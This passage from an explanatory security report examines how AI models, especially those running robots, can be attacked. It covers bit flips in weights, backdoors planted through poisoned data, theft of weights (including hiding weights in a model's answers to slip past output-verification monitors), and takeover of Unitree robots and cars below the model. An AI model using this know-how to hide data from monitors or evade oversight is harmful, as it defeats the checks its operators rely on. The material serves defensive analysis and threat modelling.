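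TFL also requires the attacker to have the weights and run a program on the victim's computer. The paper reports finding about 5.5 million bits that Rowhammer could flip on a computer with 8 gigabytes of older DDR3 memory, but it gives no separate results for a TFL attack carried out this way. At two bytes per weight, the smallest of the three models takes about 16 gigabytes, so it wouldn't have fit in this computer's memory. The evidence that TFL can change a model's answers therefore comes mainly from flipping bits in software.

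A third kind of attack leaves the model working but makes it write too much. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) targets mixture-of-experts models, which divide some layers into many small networks called experts. For each token, a router scores every expert and uses only the highest-scoring ones. The researchers found that a few experts were especially active when a model was about to produce the token that ends its answer. If the router stops selecting these experts, the model may keep writing until it reaches the operator's length limit. Customers who pay by the token then pay more, and the GPU has less time for other requests.

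The attack flips three bits in the router for each of these experts. In Mixtral, a model with 47 billion weights, it flipped 111 bits to target 37 experts. Mixtral's answers became roughly 26 to 51 times as long on two classification tests and a summarising test, but only 48% longer on a fourth test. Accuracy on the classification tests stayed at 80% or above, though the summaries got worse. In GPT-OSS-20B, 75 flips made answers about 3 to 7 times as long.

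Output grew even more in the DeepSeek model tested, but one version of the attack reduced the model's accuracy on a classification test from 92% to 2%. The paper's headline figure, an average increase of 5,912%, comes from switching experts off by hand rather than flipping bits. Large percentages are also easy to reach when the normal answer is short. A two-token answer that runs to the study's limit of 1,024 tokens has grown by 51,100%.

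Lin and colleagues simulated all the flips in software and assumed that the attacker knows the weights. OpenVLA would not be vulnerable to this attack, because it always produces seven tokens per action. But many robots use a second model to plan in words, as π0.7 does, and an endless plan could delay the next instruction.

### What error-correcting memory can stop

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. According to Lin and colleagues, the cards they studied appear to keep one byte of check bits for every group of 16 bytes of data. This is enough to correct any single flipped bit in that group and detect any two. Three flips in one group can look like a single flip of a different bit, so the memory may flip that fourth bit too and report the error as corrected.

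Error correction would have stopped GPUHammer, and NVIDIA recommends turning it on. On an A6000, it takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3–10%. GPUBreach found two cloud providers that offered A6000 and A4000 cards with error correction off by default, possibly because of this overhead.

Even against GPUThor, error correction could have repaired about 99.8% of the flips. With error correction off, the attack caused about 57,000 flips in four banks of an A6000, but only 53 pairs fell within the same 16-byte group. Still, an attacker who keeps going will eventually cause errors that the memory can't repair. With error correction on, the attack caused 94 errors that the memory could detect but not correct, and one triple flip that it corrected wrongly.

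With error correction, an attack on the weights mostly causes outages instead of wrong answers. A detected double flip shuts down everything running on the card, which then needs a reset. On the A6000, the attack caused about one such failure an hour. A robot whose model ran on this card would stop receiving commands each time. It probably would not make a wrong movement first, because programs on the GPU keep running for only about 10 milliseconds after the error, and OpenVLA needs about 167 milliseconds to compute one action.

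Lin and colleagues flipped bits in page tables instead of weights and took control of the host computer in the ten milliseconds before the GPU shut down. This worked only on computers without IOMMU protection, which limits the GPU's access to main memory. With the triple flip, the GPU did not shut down, and the attack succeeded even with the IOMMU enabled. The researchers needed about four days to find suitable bits and less than two minutes to use them.

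These results apply to a limited range of hardware. GPUThor caused bit flips on four NVIDIA workstation cards with the same type of memory, but not on any of the newer cards or cards with other memory types that the researchers tried. Many data-centre GPUs use a different type, HBM. Attackers may find other patterns that work on HBM, but these results don't show that a large cloud model is as exposed as one on an A6000.

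Operators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, which may mean an attack is in progress, but the counter on these cards becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Giving each customer a whole GPU keeps customers from hammering each other's weights, but it doesn't keep them from attacking the host computer.

### Checking the weights in memory

A checksum or signature on the model file cannot detect changes made to the weights in memory after the engine has loaded them. To detect those, an operator can compute a checksum of the weights in memory and compare it with one from a clean copy. Any flipped bit changes the checksum, however small its effect on the model. But the check reads every weight, so an operator will not want to run it before each command. If a robot carries out six commands a second and the operator checks every ten minutes, the robot could carry out up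 to 3,600 commands with altered weights before the next check.

*BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) reviews several other methods that try to find errors faster. One uses the lowest bit of each weight as a parity bit, set so that the weight has an even number of ones. A single flip makes the number odd, and the system then sets the weight to zero. Two flips in the same weight keep the number even, so the check doesn't detect them.

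Another method, LM-Fix, regularly runs the model on the same test input and compares the output with a stored one. It can miss flips that barely change the output for that input, and an attacker who knows the input could look for such flips. A simple search for unusually large weights would catch a value of 32,768, but it would miss the changes made by SBFA and TFL, which keep every altered weight within its layer's normal range.

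BitFlipScope tries to locate the damage from bit flips. With a clean copy of the model, it compares the two models' internal values and then checks individual weights only where those values differ. Without a clean copy, it makes each block of layers contribute between 40% less and 40% more than usual and measures how much the model's error changes. A damaged block should stand out. This method can find a flip that makes the model worse in general, but a flip that affects only one question might not show up in the test data.

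Any comparison with a reference copy works only if that copy is clean. If the model learned a backdoor from poisoned data, the developer's own copy contains it too, so the checksums match and the developer can sign the file in good faith.

### Looking for a backdoor

To find a backdoor in such a model, a tester has to look for the behaviour, but trying every possible trigger is impractical. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 33 trillion sequences of three tokens, and testing a thousand of them per second would take about a thousand years. Getting close to the trigger doesn't help much either, since similar phrases did not activate the German backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

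Detectors therefore look for indirect signs. STRIP, one of the tools that performed poorly against AiSpy, mixes a suspicious picture with other pictures and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. A strong trigger tends to force the same answer whatever else the picture shows. This works only if the suspicious picture contains the trigger and the trigger survives the mixing. A backdoor that needs two conditions at once, or that changes the answer only slightly, would be harder to find this way.

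Instead of searching, a developer can train the model further on data they trust and hope that the backdoor fades. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that this helps, but don't show how many training steps it takes before a developer can be confident that the backdoor is gone. A developer who doesn't know the trigger also can't measure whether the extra training has worked.

In a robot, the trigger for a backdoor might be an object, a colour or the position of a cup on a table, and the harmful behaviour might be a grip that opens half a second too early. To find the backdoor, a tester would have to show the camera the right scene and then distinguish the result from an ordinary error. OpenVLA fails often enough without tampering that a few dropped objects would not reveal a backdoor.

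## What does an attacker gain by stealing the weights?

An attacker who steals the weights can run the copy, alter it and study it in private. Unlike planting a backdoor or flipping bits, theft doesn't change what the model does, because the thief only reads the weights. The robot or chatbot works as before, its checksums still match, and the owner may never notice. An owner who does notice can't take back the copy, whereas they could restore altered weights from a backup.

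### What a copy is good for

Most simply, the attacker gets a model that somebody else paid to train. In a report on securing model weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so $78 million would pay for over 15 trillion tokens. The attacker also needs suitable hardware. OpenVLA runs on one high-end consumer GPU, but a model with a trillion weights needs several data-centre GPUs.

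The developer also can't control a stolen copy. A company that hosts its own model can filter requests, record them and ban accounts, but it can't do any of this on a thief's computer. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but whoever holds the weights can remove that behaviour. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes this for models that anyone can download. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless". A stolen model should be just as easy to alter, since the thief has the same kind of file. OpenVLA has no refusals to remove, because it outputs only movements.

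The third use is planning attacks on the original. To make an adversarial example, an input altered so that a model misreads it, the attacker needs to know how each number in the input affects the output. These effects make up a gradient. With a copy, an attacker can compute the whole gradient at once, for about the cost of a few ordinary runs. Without one, they have to estimate it from the model's answers. The most direct way is to change one input number at a time:

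effect of number *i* ≈ (output after a small change to *i* − original output) / size of the change

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. OpenVLA answers six queries a second, so estimating the effect of each number by changing them one at a time would take about seven hours, and an attack usually needs many such estimates. This calculation overstates the advantage of having a copy, because better methods change many pixels at once and get a rougher estimate from far fewer queries. But it also assumes that the attacker sees the model's scores. If they see only the chosen action, the estimate is harder to make, because a small change to the picture often won't change the action.

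The bit-flip experiments also suggest that a copy of the weights helps an attacker. Lin and colleagues could ruin a model without knowing its weights, but Guo and colleagues needed the weights to make a model give a particular wrong answer. The two groups used different attacks on different models, so their results don't show how much a copy helps. A copy also lets an attacker practise without sending the operator any suspicious queries.

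### Routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories, based on published evidence and interviews with about 30 experts. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods, mostly to steal other kinds of data.

An attacker may not need to reach the main copy of the weights. Training leaves behind intermediate versions of the model, and researchers make temporary copies that the security team may not know about. RAND gives the example of Uber, where attackers exploited backups of user data that were less secure than the main system.

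Employees may already have access to the weights. The experts generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk, but disagreed about how many people can safely have access. Some wanted to reduce the number to a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. RAND recommends that researchers use programs that return results without letting them read the weights directly.

According to RAND, at least one leading model, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024. RAND cites press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

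Encrypting the stored weights doesn't stop an attacker who has broken into an inference server from copying them, because an ordinary engine has to decrypt the weights to use them. Protected hardware can make copying them harder.

If a robot holds its own model, anyone who buys or steals the robot also has the storage that contains the weights. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 papers on models that run on phones, vehicles and other devices. Developers often isolate such models in software or protected hardware, but many studies have found ways around these protections. About half of the defences reviewed address theft of the model or other intellectual property. None of them addresses adversarial attacks, which are the subject of about a third of the attack papers.

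RAND defines five security levels by the attackers a system can probably stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals who look for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations |

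In 2024, RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible". A company can't reach a level by being strong in only one area, because excellent network security doesn't stop a bribed employee.

### How long a theft takes

A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 2.2 hours over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. At 10 megabits per second it takes 9.3 days, which gives the owner a much better chance of noticing the theft and cutting the connection.

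RAND suggests far lower limits for researchers who run their own programs on the weights. In one example, their results leave the server at no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. The table shows how long a copy would take at each speed. The last row assumes that a thief has compressed OpenVLA to 1.15 bits per weight.

| Model | 1 gigabit per second | 10 megabits per second | 400 kilobytes per hour |
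|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights, 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 285 years |
| OpenVLA, 14 gigabytes | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 4 years |
| OpenVLA compressed, 1 gigabyte | 8 seconds | 13 minutes | 15 weeks |

For SL4, RAND proposes that hardware limit all traffic leaving the protected computers, for example to 5% of the size of the weights per year. This is hard to combine with a popular public service. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) considers a model the size of GPT-4, estimated at 3.6 TB, that sends ten pages of text a day to each of 100 million users. The answers alone come to 3 TB a day, so the service would use up its yearly limit in about an hour and a half.

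If the operator spread the work over 10,000 servers and applied the limit to each one separately, an attacker who controlled all of them could take a different piece of the model from each without any server exceeding its limit. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would do little good and seriously harm legitimate use.

### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

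If the operator inspects outgoing traffic, an attacker on the server can use steganography to hide the weights in the model's answers. For example, whenever two words are about equally likely, the attacker could choose one to send a 0 and the other to send a 1. The answers still read normally, and the attacker collects them through ordinary customer accounts.

Brown and colleagues estimate the time this takes with the formula

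days = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

*M* is the model's size in bits, and *c* is the fraction of that size left after compression. *E* is the number of bits each account receives per day, *N* is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and *s* is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. The calculation assumes that *N* is 200,000 and *s* is one tenth.

With text alone and no compression, the theft takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. Compressing the model to 1/32 of its size reduces this to 188 days. If each account also receives one picture a day, the compressed theft takes less than four days. Brown and colleagues also assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day, which would give the attacker an 83% chance of completing the 188-day theft but only about a 0.25% chance of completing the 6,000-day one.

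These estimates depend on how far the thief can compress the model without ruining it. Operators usually compress a model only as far as they can while still running it efficiently. A thief can compress the weights much further, then expand them after the theft and repair some of the damage with more training.

Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model that scored 56.5% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, where guessing would score about 25%. After they compressed it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 and repaired it with further training, it scored 54.9%. At 0.58 bits per weight, close to the 1/32 in the estimate, it scored 48.4%. A model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, though it received much less repair training. Larger models seem to compress with smaller errors in their weights, but the researchers did not fully test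 how well the largest one worked after compression.

The estimate of less than four days is therefore optimistic for the attacker. It also assumes that 200,000 fake accounts are no more likely to attract attention than a few, and it leaves out the work of compressing the model on the victim's server.

Checking outputs on a trusted engine slows hidden transfers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same-seed comparison described earlier, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden can change a token only where ordinary rounding could explain the difference. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic. The researchers mainly aim to help companies move from SL3 to SL4.

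By their estimate, stealing a 1 TB model from a service that sends about 1 TB a day would then take over 200 days instead of one. They point out that a model stolen this slowly may be out of date when the last piece arrives. However, the estimate doesn't include strong compression. If the model used one byte per weight and the thief compressed it to 1.15 bits per weight, the theft would take about four weeks.

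Even strict checks can miss small secrets. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), some attackers who knew the random seed and sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, sending a terabyte of weights would take about 270 trillion tokens. But an attacker who already had an encrypted copy of the weights would need only the encryption key, and a 256-bit key would take about 8,500 tokens.

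Brown and colleagues also tested changes to the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3–10% harder to compress. Another defence regularly rewrites the weights on the server without changing the model's outputs, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. For example, if a number is multiplied by a weight of 2 and then by a weight of 3, the server could change the weights to 4 and 1.5, because their product is still 6. The researchers found a way to make a stolen layer usable again, but rebuilding a whole model was much harder.

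They preferred a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records where and when a copy was in use. Computing it for one layer took a tenth of a second, and it survived a short period of further training. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. A watermark also doesn't prevent theft, and the owner can read it only after obtaining the stolen weights, which a thief may never publish.

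### Why traffic limits don't protect a robot's own model

A thief with physical access to the robot can copy the weights from its storage, so limiting its network connection doesn't prevent the theft. OpenVLA's 14 gigabytes of weights would fit on an ordinary memory stick.

A limit on how much data the robot can send could still help against a remote attacker, but it would have to be very low. A cap of 5% of the model's size per year would let the robot send about 2 megabytes a day, enough for only a few camera pictures. RAND warns that traffic limits may become impractical if much smaller models become dangerous enough to protect.

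### Side channels

A processor's power use, radio emissions and timing can depend slightly on the numbers it is processing. In a side-channel attack, the attacker measures these effects to work out what the numbers are.

A common method is correlation power analysis. The attacker records power use while the processor handles known inputs, guesses a weight and predicts how the power should vary. Suppose a simple chip uses more power when a result contains more binary ones. Multiplying inputs of 1, 3 and 5 by a weight of 3 gives results with 2, 2 and 4 ones, while a weight of 5 gives 2, 4 and 3. The attacker keeps the guess that best fits the measurements. Real measurements are noisy, so this takes many recordings.

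Researchers have recovered weights from small networks on simple chips. Larger processors do many multiplications at once, so the effects of those multiplications on the power supply overlap. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier attack on a highly parallel chip that recovered weights from only the first two layers, and only for the simplest type of filter.

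*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) discusses the small GPUs used in robots, such as NVIDIA's Jetson. According to the paper, no known attack has recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from such a device, and weights pose problems for attackers that encryption keys don't. One likely reason is that weights of 0.50 and 0.51 give almost the same results, so an attacker's measurements barely distinguish them, whereas a small error in a key usually changes the results completely. There are also far more weights to recover. At one per second, recovering OpenVLA's 7 billion would take over 220 years.

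But an attacker may not need all the weights, as *Kraken* (2026) points out. If a company builds its robot model by retraining a few layers of a public one, for example, only those layers are secret. *Kraken* also reports detecting radio leakage from a language model running on an NVIDIA RTX 4090 from beyond the card's immediate surroundings. This shows some information escapes, but detecting a leak is much easier than recovering a whole model from it.

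According to RAND, many experts consider it infeasible to steal a large model's full weights through a side channel, because so little information leaks at a time. Stealing a decryption key or password this way is more realistic.

### Reconstructing a model from its answers

Customers of a service can try to calculate the weights from the model's answers. This is easy for a very simple model. If a classifier computes a score of *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* and reveals it, an attacker can send the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first answer gives *b*, and subtracting it from the other two gives *w*₁ and *w*₂. In a large model, each answer depends on billions of weights through many non-linear steps, so this method doesn't work.

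The last layer is an exception. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered this layer from two of OpenAI's older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They estimated that recovering the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000.

The last layer computes the logits as *W* × *h*, where *W* is its table of weights and *h* is a list of *d* internal values. The vocabulary is much larger than *d*, so the logits cannot all vary independently. If *d* were 2, an attacker who had seen two sufficiently different lists of logits could write every later list as a mixture of them. An attacker can therefore find *d* by counting the independent lists, and it was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. The attacker can also compute *W* from the same lists, but cannot tell which of many equivalent forms the developer used.

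The last layer is only a small part of a model. In Llama 2, the language model inside OpenVLA, it has about 131 million of the 7 billion weights, or less than 2%. An attacker who has only this layer can't use it to generate text or to compute gradients with respect to the input.

Other attacks recover settings of the inference engine. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) estimates that it takes up to 400,000 queries to find out how a service's sampler chooses tokens. At the time, that cost between $0.80 and $40, depending on the model.

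### Training an imitation

An attacker can also use a model's answers as training examples for another model, which is called distillation. The new model has different weights but learns to behave similarly. Limits meant to keep weights on a server don't prevent this, because the attacker needs only ordinary answers. The provider can limit how many queries each customer sends, but an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts.

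Distillation can be cheap when the original model does a narrow job. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes imitating commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Collecting the training examples cost about $88 for OpenAI's model and $68 for Cohere's. Broader abilities are harder to copy. Brown and colleagues note that imitations of language models usually perform significantly worse than the originals.

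Reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its final answer, could make better training material. Townsend (2026) reports in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that researchers exploited a flaw in an OpenAI service to move these traces between models. The security company Xint said this could make distillation cheaper, but its statement is not evidence that anyone had built a rival model this way.

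In July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was looking into whether Chinese companies had used distillation to train their models on leading American ones, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Models Going Rogue Fuels Debate on Cybersecurity*. He called the practice "IP theft". Experts disagreed about how much companies such as Moonshot relied on it.

An imitation can also help an attacker design misleading inputs, because the attacker can compute its gradients. But its weights differ from the original's, so an input that misleads the imitation may not mislead the original. An attacker with an exact copy can test the input before using it, though a different camera angle or lighting may still change the result on a real robot.

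## How can an attacker take over the device without touching the model?

An attacker can move a robot's arm without access to its weights or inference engine. The engine's commands travel through ordinary electronics to the motor, and an attacker can insert their own commands along the way. Most of the detailed evidence comes from cars and from robots made by the Chinese company Unitree.

### From the model's output to the motor

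Suppose, as in the earlier example, that OpenVLA's output means a joint should turn by 0.02 radians. Software on the robot's computer sends this target to the device controller. Many robots send it through ROS 2, robot software in which programs publish messages on named topics and other programs subscribe to them. The device controller calculates the turning force needed and sends that value to a motor driver, a circuit that connects the motor to the power supply.

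The driver typically switches the supply on and off thousands of times a second, a method called pulse-width modulation. The motor responds to the average voltage:

average voltage = supply voltage × fraction of the time the supply is on

If a 24-volt supply is on for a quarter of the time, the motor gets an average of 6 volts. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, place these signals at the boundary between the hardware and the software that controls it. The checks usually get weaker closer to the motor:

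| Receiver | Intended sender | What a basic receiver checks |
|---|---|---|
| Device controller | The robot's computer or a remote control | The message's format, and sometimes a password or key |
| Motor driver | The device controller | The message's format and a checksum |
| Motor | The motor driver | Nothing |

An attacker who breaks in at a higher level of control can rely more on the machine's own software. For example, an attacker who tells a humanoid robot to walk forward can leave the balancing to its motion software. One who controls the motor currents directly must also keep the robot balanced or it will fall over, though a fall may be enough for someone who only wants to cause damage.

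In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took apart a Unitree G1 humanoid and found separate programs for motion, speech and remote connections. The language model that interprets speech is therefore only one possible source of commands.

### Wireless connections and cloud services

Owners can also steer the G1 with an app or a radio remote control. In their talk *Skynet Starter Kit*, given at a hacker congress in Hamburg in December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao presented several ways to take over the robot. According to heise online's *39C3*, the remote control's signal is unencrypted. The robot recognises its remote mainly by a two-byte value, which has only 65,536 possibilities, so an attacker can try them all. In a recorded demonstration, the researchers steered a G1 without its pairing password and without ever having had physical access to it.

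Attackers could also take over Unitree's robots through Bluetooth, which the robots use to receive the name and password of the owner's Wi-Fi network. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes UniPwn, an attack that Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed in September 2025. The robots protected the Bluetooth messages with keys built into their software, but Makris had already published those keys. Anyone who had them could send a command disguised as Wi-Fi settings, and the robot would run it with full administrator rights. NVD (2025), the US government's vulnerability database, lists the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1 as affected. The published demonstration only restarted a robot, but administrator rights would allow an attacker to do much more.

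In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme disclosed another Bluetooth attack on the G1. By then each robot apparently had its own key, but Unitree's cloud service gave a robot's key to anyone with a free account, without checking who owned the robot. Laflamme combined this flaw with a memory error in the robot's Bluetooth software (Paganini, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, 2026). According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), the attack gives full control of the computer that directs the robot's movement.

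A compromised G1 could then attack others within Bluetooth range. Laflamme tested this on two robots in one room, so it is unclear how well the attack would spread through a warehouse. He also found a route that needs no Bluetooth. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes how the G1 accepted control messages from its local network without a login.

Unitree's responses to these disclosures varied:

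| Disclosure | Access needed | Unitree's response |
|---|---|---|
| UniPwn, September 2025 | Bluetooth range | Stopped replying to the researchers in July, then announced on 29 September that it had completed most fixes |
| Remote control, December 2025 | Radio range | Said it could fix the flaw only in the next hardware generation |
| Bluetooth attack, August 2026 | Bluetooth range and, until the fix, a free Unitree account | Added an ownership check to its cloud service and paid a $4,000 reward |
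| Network attack, August 2026 | The robot's local network | Paid a $1,000 reward |

The ownership check stopped strangers from getting a robot's key from the cloud, but the memory error was in the robot itself. The day after Laflamme's disclosure, The Hacker News reported that it could not confirm that any firmware version fixed either flaw.

The Hamburg talk also covered an attack over the internet. According to the talk's abstract, reproduced in full in Thinkst's *Skynet Starter Kit*, the researchers combined a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service with a manipulated request to the robot's language model. This gave them control of any Unitree robot connected to the internet. Unlike the attacks through the remote control or Bluetooth, this one went through a model.

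### Firmware and updates

Firmware is the software stored in a device to run its hardware. An attacker who replaces it can change how a device controller carries out every command, and the change survives a restart. For example, they could raise *K*ₚ and lower *K*_d, the constants in the control formula given earlier, so that an arm overshoots its target even though the model sends the correct one.

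Unitree encrypts its firmware updates, but an attacker can obtain the key material needed to decrypt them. According to NVD (2026), an attacker could then alter an update and the robot would still accept it. The flaw appeared to affect all Unitree products as of 26 February 2026. There was no publicly known way to install an altered update without the owner noticing, so an attacker would first need to trick the owner or get access to the robot.

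Xuangan Xiao, one of the speakers in Hamburg, demonstrated an attack that alters a robot's motion software. Unitree sells a cheaper G1 robot whose software blocks some complex movements. To hide how this works, the company wrote part of the program using about 80 instructions of its own design. The researchers decoded them in two weeks, unlocked the movements, and made the robot punch a test dummy when it heard a codeword.

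### The internal network

Many vehicles and robots connect their controllers with a CAN bus, a pair of wires that all the controllers share. Bosch developed it in the 1980s to replace the many separate cables in a car. Every controller on the bus receives every message. In the classic version, a message contains an identifier, up to eight bytes of data and a checksum.

Controllers use the identifier to determine what a message is about, such as steering or door locks, but it doesn't prove who sent the message. The checksum detects errors caused by electrical noise, but it uses no secret key, so an attacker can calculate a correct one for a false message. Any device on the bus can therefore fake a message from the brake system, an attack called CAN injection.

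The identifier also sets a message's priority. If two controllers start sending at the same moment, the message with the lower identifier goes first. An attacker who constantly sends messages with the lowest identifier can keep the other controllers from using the bus.

Researchers from the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego showed in 2010 that injected messages could stop a car's engine and affect its brakes. Critics replied that someone with physical access could just cut a cable. In 2011 the same groups broke into a car remotely, but they didn't name the car or publish details of the attacks. Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek then took control of the steering in a Toyota Prius and a Ford Escape, but carmakers dismissed this too because it required physical access.

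Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, answered this objection with a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. The car's radio had a mobile connection, and one of its services accepted commands without a login. An attacker could reach that service from anywhere in the United States through the Sprint phone network.

After taking control of the radio, Valasek and Miller could not directly control the car because the radio's main chip could not send CAN messages. But it could update the firmware of a second chip that could send them, and that chip accepted unsigned firmware. After studying the original firmware for several weeks, they installed a modified version that passed their messages to the car's two CAN buses.

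Some of the messages, including those for the turn signals and door locks, worked at any speed. More dangerous ones, such as those that disabled the brakes, used commands meant for mechanics. Most controllers ignore these commands when the car is moving faster than about 5–10 miles per hour.

An attacker also has to overcome genuine messages that contradict the injected ones. When the Prius's brake controller received conflicting messages, it followed whichever kind arrived more often, so Valasek and Miller could apply the brakes by sending more messages than the real system did. The Jeep's controller instead detected the conflict and switched off collision prevention. To turn the Jeep's steering wheel, the researchers first had to stop the parking-assistance module from sending genuine messages. They needed a command meant for mechanics to do this, so the attack worked only at low speed.

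Valasek and Miller estimated that 292,000 to 471,000 vehicles were vulnerable. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million in July 2015. Sprint ended the long-range attack the same month by blocking the connection. In 2016 the two researchers showed more dangerous attacks at higher speeds. Fierce Electronics' *Car Hackers Take Control of Jeep's Steering and Braking* quotes Fiat Chrysler's objection that these attacks needed a computer plugged into the car.

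### Inserted hardware and electromagnetic interference

An attacker could also install a small circuit inside the machine, between the device controller and a motor driver, to alter a few commands and pass on the rest unchanged. Mayoral-Vilches points out that the G1's main circuit board uses many standard plug-in connectors, which make repairs easier but also give an attacker places to insert a circuit. He inferred this from the robot's construction and does not report building such a circuit. The attacker would have to open the robot, which a repair technician or previous owner could do without attracting much attention.

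Electromagnetic interference can alter a signal without a physical connection. A wire acts as an antenna, so a strong radio signal creates a small voltage in it. The receiver may read this voltage as part of a command.

Small servo motors are a simple target because the length of a pulse sets the position of many of them. If pulses of 1 to 2 milliseconds cover a range of 90 degrees, interference that lengthens a pulse from 1.5 to 1.6 milliseconds turns the motor another 9 degrees. Researchers have moved small servos this way in the laboratory.

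Driving a large motor directly would take far more power than interfering with the weak signal that controls it, so an attacker would target the control signal. The attacker's signal has to suit the particular wiring, and it weakens quickly with distance and further with shielding. An attacker within radio range of a robot such as the G1 would find it much easier to use Bluetooth or the remote control's radio.

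### Demonstrations and real victims

The Jeep and Unitree cases are demonstrations by researchers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns* quotes the company as saying that no criminal had remotely hacked one of its vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), from the US road-safety regulator, records no complaints, crashes or injuries related to the flaw.

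Thieves use CAN injection to steal cars. They reach the bus, for example through the wiring behind a headlight, and connect a device that sends false messages. The car then behaves as if the owner's key were present. The thieves need only a few minutes beside the car and no internet connection.

Attackers have also targeted programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and other industrial machines. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010. It altered Siemens controllers at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant so that centrifuges spun at damaging speeds, while operators saw recordings of normal readings. In November 2023, attackers took over a Unitronics controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and staff had to run the affected pumps by hand.

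The industrial controllers did not run a learned model, and the Jeep attack did not involve one, though the Jeep's lane-keeping camera may have used trained image recognition. The G1 uses ChatGPT to interpret voice commands and has image-recognition models on board. So the evidence of real attacks comes mainly from machines without AI, while the evidence for AI-equipped robots comes from demonstrations. This probably matters less than it seems to, because the attacks on the G1's radio and Bluetooth would work just as well if the robot had no language model.

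### Why the model's training and refusals don't help

An attacker can bypass the model by sending commands directly to the device controller. For example, if a robot's language model has learned never to hit anyone, an attacker can still send the controller a command to punch. The model's training has no effect because the model never receives the command and so can't refuse it. Tricking the model into giving a harmful command is a different attack, which needs no access to the electronics.

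The checks described in earlier sections don't help either. The weights match their checksum, the model file has a valid signature, and a trusted engine computes exactly the same outputs. Yet the arm may move 10 centimetres when the engine's log shows a command for 1 centimetre.

An operator can look for such a takeover by comparing the commands with the measured joint positions. But the device controller usually supplies those measurements, so an attacker who controls it can falsify them, as Stuxnet did. A camera or sensor with its own connection gives a more reliable comparison.

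### How the model reacts to movements it didn't command

The model doesn't receive the attacker's command, but the resulting movement appears in its next camera image. The model then outputs a correction, which goes through the same compromised device.

Suppose the gripper is 1 cm from its target and the model always commands a correction of half the remaining distance. Normally the error shrinks to 0.5 cm, then 0.25 cm. If an attacker multiplies every movement by *g* and the model corrects a share *k* of the error, then

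new error = (1 − *g* × *k*) × old error

With *k* = 0.5 and *g* = 5, each step multiplies the error by −1.5. The gripper overshoots by 1.5 cm, then by 2.25 cm in the other direction, then by about 3.4 cm. Each correction increases the error, even though the model's responses are sensible given its input.

OpenVLA's bins limit the swings, because in the earlier example no command can exceed 2 cm. The gripper ends up swinging about 5 cm to either side of the target. At six commands a second, it moves at about 60 cm per second, five times the speed the bins would normally allow.

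An attacker can instead produce a steady error by adding 1 cm in the same direction to every movement. The error grows until it reaches 2 cm, when the model's 1 cm correction cancels the added 1 cm. The gripper then keeps missing by 2 cm, which looks much more like poor calibration than an attack.

Models that plan in chunks are slower to react. π0.7 carries out up to half a second of movements before it switches to a new chunk, so it may spend that time following a plan that no longer fits the arm's position. The new position may also be unlike anything in the training data, where the arm usually moved as commanded.

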